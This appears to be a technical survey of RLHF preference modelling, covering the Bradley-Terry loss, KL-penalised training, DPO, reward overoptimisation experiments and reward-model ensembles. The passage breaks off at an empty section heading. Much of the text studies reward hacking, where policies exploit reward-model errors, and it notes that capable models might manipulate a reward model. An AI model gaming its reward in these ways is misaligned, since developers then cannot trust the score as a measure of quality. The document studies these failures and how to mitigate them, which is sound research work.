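# Improving preference modelling for RLHF: ensembles, annotator disagreement and the limits of pairwise comparisons

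## How comparisons become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices so that it gives a score to any prompt and response. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In this role the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

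RLHF suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Choosing is also easier than grading. An annotator may be sure which of two responses is safer or more accurate without knowing whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 (an example from Zhao's 2026 monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

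Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep reinforcement learning. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots and picked the better clip in each pair. The system learned from feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. Other teams used the method for text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the wide mix of requests that users sent to OpenAI's models. Annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training.

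### One comparison, step by step

In February 2025, Lambert asked two commercial chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A describes a fish with a small bowl and an ocean in its heart. Poem B plays on the three-second memory that makes every lap feel new. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. If an annotator reads both and picks A, the database gains one entry containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

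In Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline, both responses in a comparison usually came from the policy itself. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by annotators, using about 13,000 prompts. It then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had about 40 contractors rank them. To save time, each contractor ranked four to nine responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass. Keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together in one training step prevented this.

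The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The developers replace the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-word predictions, with one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

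A choice is a yes-or-no event and a score is a real number, so the two need a link. Bradley and Terry supposed that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual change of variable: write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r may be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

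P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of the chance that one defeats the other.

Suppose the reward model currently gives poem A a score of 1.2 and poem B a score of 0.5. The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the model predicts that about two in three annotators would choose A.

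The training loss follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its comparisons. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Averaged over the dataset D, the result is

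L = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with x the prompt, y_w the response the annotator chose and y_l the one the annotator rejected. This is ordinary logistic regression whose only input is a difference between two scores.

For the goldfish poems the annotator chose A, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. Its slope with respect to the difference in scores is −(1 − 0.67), or −0.33, so the update raises A's score and lowers B's. Had the annotator chosen B, the loss would have been 1.10 and the slope 0.67, giving a stronger update in the opposite direction. A choice changes the model more when the model gave it a low probability. The update changes the network's parameters, which all prompts share, so a choice between two poems also shifts the scores of responses that no annotator has seen. This makes a reward model useful, since a policy will soon produce responses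 outside the dataset, but it also introduces errors.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to both poems' scores gives 101.2 and 100.5, but the difference is still 0.7 and the prediction is still 0.67. Zhao states the general result that, for any function c(x) of the prompt alone, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical predictions for every comparison, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. Because c(x) can differ between prompts, a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax explanation don't show that the poem is better. A score of zero also has no meaning until somebody assigns it one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero, while Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

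Multiplying both scores by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the prediction. Doubling both poems' scores doubles the gap to 1.4 and raises the prediction from 0.67 to 0.80. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, are therefore imprecise when they call the reward "scale-free" because only differences count. Under the model, the size of the gap represents how consistently people choose the higher-scoring poem.

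### What the model assumes

The formula gives each response to a prompt a single score, which has to cover tone, accuracy, length and tact. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, so the scores cannot form a cycle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising one numerical utility, which would justify using a single score. Lambert argues that essentially none of those axioms hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing and can run in cycles.

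The score also doesn't take into account who made each choice. All the annotators' choices go into one dataset, as if they shared the same tastes. As a partial check, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by annotators in the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for those in the training groups. The drop is small, but all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked under the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers.

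Bradley–Terry also assumes that choices become more predictable as the gap between two scores grows. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.7 gives 67%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a large enough gap gives near certainty. But real annotators also make mistakes on easy cases. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05. The predicted probability then never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap, and a single careless answer cannot change the scores much.

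Finally, the method treats an annotator's choice as a measure of what people want. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the annotators had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users meant. Their choices also depended on the instructions they were given. The team told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the data that trained the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the team said it really cared about.

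Few people who use the model believe all this literally. The 2025 textbook calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. Zhao defends it because it gives a simple loss, but denies that it captures every source of variation in people's choices. That defence is fair for predicting choices, but weaker once the score becomes a target, because training then favours the highest-scoring responses, including those that score highly because of an error in the approximation.

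### Two uses of the score

The simpler use is best-of-n. The policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy itself doesn't change. With n = 16, the developer generates sixteen responses to show one, and the output can't be better than the best of them. Since the procedure only ranks responses to a single prompt, the arbitrary constant doesn't affect which one is chosen.

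The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each adjustment. Maximising the score alone would let the policy wander off to responses unlike any that annotators had compared, where the reward model is guessing, and so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

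E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response the policy draws, and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The KL divergence is the average, over prompts and over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses the old one found unlikely. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Ouyang and colleagues charged the penalty token by token, and in their main models they added a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because performance on some public benchmarks had dropped without it.

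For a fixed reward this objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. If the reference policy wrote only our two poems, and each half the time, then at β = 1 the trained policy would favour A by e^0.7, about two to one. At β = 0.1 it would favour A by e^7, about 1,100 to one. A mild preference of two annotators in three has become a near certainty in the output, and the only thing that changed was β. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt makes no difference, because Z(x) absorbs it. For real language models nobody can list all possible responses to compute Z(x), and PPO approaches the solution by sampling.

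Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges this equation to write the reward as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt. It then puts that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As Raheja and Pochhi note, DPO still assumes that one score per response explains people's choices.

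### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's prediction of 0.67 may reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as more is collected. Ouyang and colleagues' dataset was over 96% English, so a reward model trained on it has little basis for scoring a poem in Welsh, and several thousand comparisons of Welsh poems would help. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves. If a third of annotators prefer the fish with the short memory, asking ten thousand more people will estimate that fraction more precisely, but it won't make the next person's choice any easier to predict.

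*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing uncertainty estimates in reward models, uses a standard identity to separate them. Let Y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the reward model's parameters, about which the data leave some doubt. Then

Var(Y) = Var over θ of E[Y | θ] + E over θ of Var(Y | θ).

The first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose two reward models fit the training data equally well, but one gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other gives it 50%. The average prediction is 0.7. The disagreement between the models contributes a variance of 0.04. The randomness that remains within each model contributes the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The total is 0.21, the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability 0.7. More data would remove the 0.04 and move the 0.17 to the value implied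 by the true split of opinion.

A single reward model outputs one number per response, so it cannot show this division. The usual Bradley–Terry set-up assigns all the aleatoric uncertainty to the final choice and treats the underlying reward as fixed but hard to estimate. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary, giving each response a mean score and a spread. *RewardUQ* explains that this flattens the logistic curve, so for any given gap between the means, a larger spread keeps the predicted probability closer to one half.

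### Where human comparisons still enter

Human annotators are no longer the only source of training signal. When a program can check the answer, as with mathematics problems or code that has a test suite, developers can reward correctness directly, without a reward model. They can also use programs to build comparisons. For instructions such as "respond in all lowercase", Lambert describes sampling one response with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, using a few lines of code to check which response complies, and recording that one as chosen. He reports that in such narrow domains, pairs built this way can beat pairs that a person judged for quality. Another language model can also do the choosing, which is known as AI feedback. The reward model's loss is the same whether a person, a program or a model supplied the label.

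People still judge comparisons that have no right answer to check against, such as which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. Developers collect these judgements from paid annotators, from users of products such as ChatGPT who are shown two responses side by side, and from public sites where visitors vote between anonymous models. Lambert estimates that a typical multi-batch annotation contract costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the instructions are refined. He also calls preference data collection the most opaque part of post-training. Very few developers of open models release both their human comparisons and their collection method, so outsiders can rarely tell how much a reward model was trained on human choices and how much on another model's.

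## What happens when a system is optimised against a learned reward

A policy trained to raise a reward model's score learns from the model's mistakes as well as from its correct judgements. At first the score and the true quality of the responses usually rise together, but with further optimisation the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

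### Selecting for errors

A response's score is its true quality plus the reward model's error. A response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimising for the score also selects for overestimates. Even if the errors average zero across all responses, they are positive on average among the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a response's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an expected score of about 2.5, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an expected score of about 4.6. In both cases, half of the expected score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general result for this case: a response with score s has an expected quality of s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality)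 + Var(error)).

In this case the responses are worse than their scores indicate, but quality still rises with every increase in the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the scores rise. This can happen when optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among the compared responses, the reward model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer improves the answer. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to account for most of the decline they measured.

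### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had seen overoptimisation before 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because tracking true quality throughout a training run takes very many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project and defined its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. The team kept back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and used the gold model only to measure the results.

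One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. On single prompts the gold score changes erratically with n, and at n = 30,000 an answer about potholes brought it back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls.

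Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

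### How far best-of-n moves the policy

KL divergence from the initial policy served as the measure of how much optimisation had taken place. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all the responses that the initial policy might give by their scores, and let u be the chance that a fresh draw scores lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has the density n · u^(n−1), which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws:

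KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[log u] = −1/n. For n = 12,500, log n is 9.43 and the second term is almost exactly 1, so the KL divergence is about 8.4 nats. At this point doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats.

The derivation assumes that each possible response is so unlikely that no two draws coincide. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had used as an exact value, is in general only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely responses, best-of-n can at most pick the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate for long, open-ended answers that the policy almost never repeats, but for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" it is too high even at n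 = 20. Charts that use it can therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved the policy.

### The fitted curves

Let d = √KL, and set the initial policy's average score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient for moving away from the reference policy.) In the first curve, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gold score returns to its starting value. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or about n = 1,400. By n = 12,500 it has fallen to about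 1.22. The decline is slow because moving the policy further takes a large increase in n.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula can't be accurate near the starting point, but the alternatives tested either fitted the data less well or extrapolated less well.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had results only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is stronger evidence for the form than a good fit to existing data. β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which the researchers interpret as a gain in robustness. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance.

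A KL distance from the initial policy that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the last step produced. Reinforcement learning therefore used far more KL to reach the same score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

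### The same pattern without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method, and GPT-4 judged how often the summaries beat those in the dataset.

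As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then deteriorated. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. That exception qualifies the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the pattern is remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall without determining its formula.

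This happens because DPO derives its reward from the policy's own probabilities, and its loss depends only on differences in this reward between responses that annotators compared. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, where the dataset compares the first two responses twice, with opposite results. If the reference policy gives those two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The new policy could give each a probability of one half, or give both almost none and put the rest on the third response, which nobody compared. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

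### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposes a law in which the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence the developer allows.

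In the theoretical model, each response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the responses is relevant. The gain is then subject to two separate limits.

The KL budget sets one limit on the gain. A policy that chooses without regard to quality has an average gain of zero. A standard inequality shows that a policy K nats away from it has an average gain of at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K). This agrees with the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, where the gold score is roughly αd, or α√K.

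The amount of comparison data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about any other responses. At best, a policy can pick the highest-quality response among those 2pM. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), so the gain grows no faster than the square root of log(pM).

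Some datasets come close to this limit. If annotators compare every pair among √(2M) responses, they use about M comparisons and the developer can rank the whole set. For large M, the logarithm of √(2M) is about half the logarithm of M, so the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The law also holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow as log(pM). A smaller budget leaves part of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

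Under this law, extra data increases the attainable gain only modestly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 multiplies the gain by √(log 1,000,000 / log 10,000) = √1.5, an increase of about 22%, provided that K does not limit the gain and every comparison bears on the prompt. If only one comparison in a hundred is relevant, the effective numbers are 100 and 10,000, and the gain rises by about 41% from a lower base. If K is already the smaller term, the extra comparisons do not increase the gain.

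To test the dependence on M, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192 on 128 held-out prompts. With noise-free labels, the line a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this score (R²). Noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered R² to about 95 to 96%. The results were similar when the team replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective.

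These results are good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, growth in proportion to M gave an R² of only 0.57, and growth in proportion to √M gave 0.80. The evidence for √(log M) over plain log M is weaker. The two fitted that proxy about equally well, at 0.992 and 0.990, though √(log M) did significantly better for the two larger proxies when labels were noise-free. The fitted line also contains a free constant a, so the 22% figure is theoretical, not measured. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises to new responses. The team also did not collect human labels or train a policy.

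### What a gold model cannot show

In all these experiments, "true quality" is another model's judgement. The results show that optimisation can exploit the differences between one model and a second model trained to imitate it. They do not measure the gap between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. If annotators choose answers that only appear correct, a gold model trained on their choices inherits the error, which then counts as quality in the experiment. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the wrong answer, the pothole, at 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, at 0.48, so the search's move to the wrong answer was measured as an improvement.

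Gold models and proxies also tend to resemble each other. Gao and colleagues built all of theirs on the GPT-3 architecture, and they warned that the results might not carry over to human judgement because of correlation between reward models. When both models share an error, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues also thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the fitted laws may break down for more capable models.

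A more recent experiment shows how uncertain a gold model's ratings can be. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. They then trained policies to write stories, using smaller models as judges. In one run, with a judge that wrote out its reasoning before choosing, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. The gold model had agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people had written all of those stories, so this is weak evidence of its reliability on an optimised policy's output. Judges that answered without reasoning usually led to higher gold ratings, but in one such run, 94% of the stories at the peak shared the same opening line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language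 model compare stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the kind with the higher gold ratings in only 42 of 80 cases.

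## Combining several reward models

A policy optimised against one reward model drifts towards responses that the model overrates. An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines into a single score. Combining scores can offset each model's errors if separately trained models overrate different responses, but it achieves little if they all overrate the same ones.

### Training the members and fixing the zero

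The developer trains k reward models, often three to five, and makes them differ. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning takes the least compute. The seed sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the comparisons. In a bootstrap ensemble, each model also has its own training set, drawn from the comparisons at random with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. Pretraining several language models with different seeds and turning each one into a reward model takes the most compute.

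The models then need a common zero. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. This is harmless in a single model but can spoil an ensemble. Suppose one model scores two poems 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. A developer who uses the lower score for each poem rates both 1. If the second model's constant is 10 higher, its scores become 12 and 11, so the lower score always comes from the first model and the second has no influence.

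Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a centring term to the Bradley–Terry loss L:

L + η · E[(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²].

The term penalises any comparison whose two scores do not add up to zero. A model can reduce the penalty at no cost to L by shifting both scores equally. Each model's zero therefore ends up near the average score of the compared responses to that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues set η to 0.01, which keeps the effect on the differences small. (Their paper adds the term to an objective that they maximise, which would push the scores away from zero. In that form the term needs a minus sign.)

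### Three rules for combining the scores

Each member scores each response, which gives k scores r₁ to r_k. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning them into one:

mean: R = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

minimum: R = min rᵢ

mean minus variance: R = m − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − m)², where m is the mean.

The minimum and the variance penalty are conservative rules, because they lower a response's score when the models disagree about it. The coefficient λ sets the size of the variance penalty. The combined score replaces the single reward in best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

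Suppose five models score three responses to a prompt. Response A is decent. Response B is poor, but the fifth model badly overrates something in it. Response C is also poor, and all five models overrate it equally.

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 6.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.45 |
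| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

If the policy produces only A and B, B has the higher mean, because one score of 6.8 outweighs four scores near 1. Both conservative rules rank A higher. B's variance is 5.3, so any λ above about 0.04 puts A ahead. Once the policy finds C, all three rules rank it first, and a larger λ would make no difference because the reward models don't disagree about C.

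Coste and colleagues state that taking the minimum score works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. This rule has no coefficient to tune, but it can reject a good response that a single model underrates. The variance penalty treats high and low outliers alike. It affects the ranking only when the models disagree more about some responses than others, since equal variance would lower every score by the same amount.

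The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat a response's reward as a probability distribution and derive one cautious score from the KL-penalised objective:

R = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where β is the KL coefficient. The ensemble's scores can stand in for the distribution, so that E is an average over the models. As β grows, this expression approaches the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero it approaches the minimum. Expanding it to second order gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). On this account, a developer who loosens the KL penalty should also combine the scores more cautiously.

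The approximation can be poor when one score is extreme. At β = 1, the full expression gives response B a score of 1.27. The matching variance rule, with λ = 0.5, gives it −0.45, which is lower than all five models' scores. Both rank B below A, but the variance rule exaggerates the gap.

### How much shared errors matter

Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean then has variance

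σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding models shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. In the earlier example, where quality and error both had variance 1, half of a high score was error. With five models whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the share of error in a high score falls to one sixth. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 and the share is 37.5%. Even with infinitely many such models, the share would be one third.

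The members' scores do not reveal the size of this shared part, because an error common to all the models looks the same as agreement on a good response. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore derives what information a developer needs from outside the ensemble to estimate the risk. New human judgements of the selected responses are the obvious candidate. The paper also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement within bootstrap ensembles was only weakly related to the models' errors, partly because all the members came from one pretrained language model.

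### Coste and colleagues: gains with simulated annotators

In 2023, Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimisation in language models, using Gao and colleagues' gold-model method. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The training data covered 46,000 prompts. In one version all the labels followed the gold model, and in the other the team flipped 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

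The main best-of-n experiment used 44-million-parameter reward models and n up to 12,500. Without label noise, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. With label noise, they were up to about 75% higher. With noisy labels, the gold score rose and then fell under the mean rule, but it did not fall anywhere in the range tested under the minimum and variance rules. The team got the best results at λ = 0.5, but most reasonable values worked.

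A percentage gain in a reward score depends on where zero lies, and here the percentages make the difference look larger than it is. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensembles' best-of-n answers higher than those of single 44-million-parameter models about 58% of the time. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figure was 72% under the mean rule and 74% under the variance rule.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited the policy's performance. Disagreement among the ensemble members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, as the policy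 moved towards responses that only some members scored highly. Under the variance rule, with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

Held-out data did not identify the best of the five reward models, so it was not a reliable way to choose one instead of combining them. In the runs without label noise, the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation when used alone, while others with lower losses did. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

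Coste and colleagues did not describe a centring term, so their minimum and variance rules may have depended partly on arbitrary differences between the models' additive constants. The results don't show how much.

### Eisenstein and colleagues: 25 models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, used human labels and varied the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with five random seeds at each size. Because no run covered the whole pretraining corpus, the seed also determined which texts a model learned from. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

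There were three tasks. The summarisation task used human comparisons of Reddit summaries, and the assistant task used human comparisons of chatbot replies. The third task concerned the factual accuracy of news summaries, and its reward models learned from labels on whether one text supports another.

The models had very similar accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. The 25 summarisation models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about outputs that one of them had selected. Before selection, the average score was 0.67. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, its choices averaged 2.88 when scored by that model, 2.63 when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 when scored by models from other runs. The gain was thus only about three quarters as large when measured by models with different pretraining.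 Two models from different pretraining runs agreed on the best of 16 summaries 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, because the comparisons determine how the models behave on similar data but not on the responses that optimisation produces. They also found that reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

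They then built ensembles of five and tested them with best-of-n, using a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons to judge how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. For the largest models, with n = 64 and the mean rule, the win rate was 90% for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for those with only different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for the average single model. The best ensemble therefore lost about a third less often than the single model. On the assistant task, with n = 32, the rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9% respectively.

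The choice of rule made little difference when Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation. Among the largest summarisation ensembles with different pretraining seeds, win rates ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90% for the mean. The conservative rules had a slight advantage only in summarisation with the smallest models. Coste and colleagues' main experiment used a reward model one fifth of that size, which may partly explain why conservative rules helped more there.

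Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did, and some ensembles then failed. The clearest case is the assistant task with the smallest reward models and the mean rule. When the team lowered the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025, the larger model's rating of the policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single reward models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds showed no such decline at the two larger reward model sizes.

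The judge may have been too lenient because it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models. The team therefore repeated the evaluation for the largest models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single models, but reward hacking was more visible, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew.

### Errors that the ensembles did not correct

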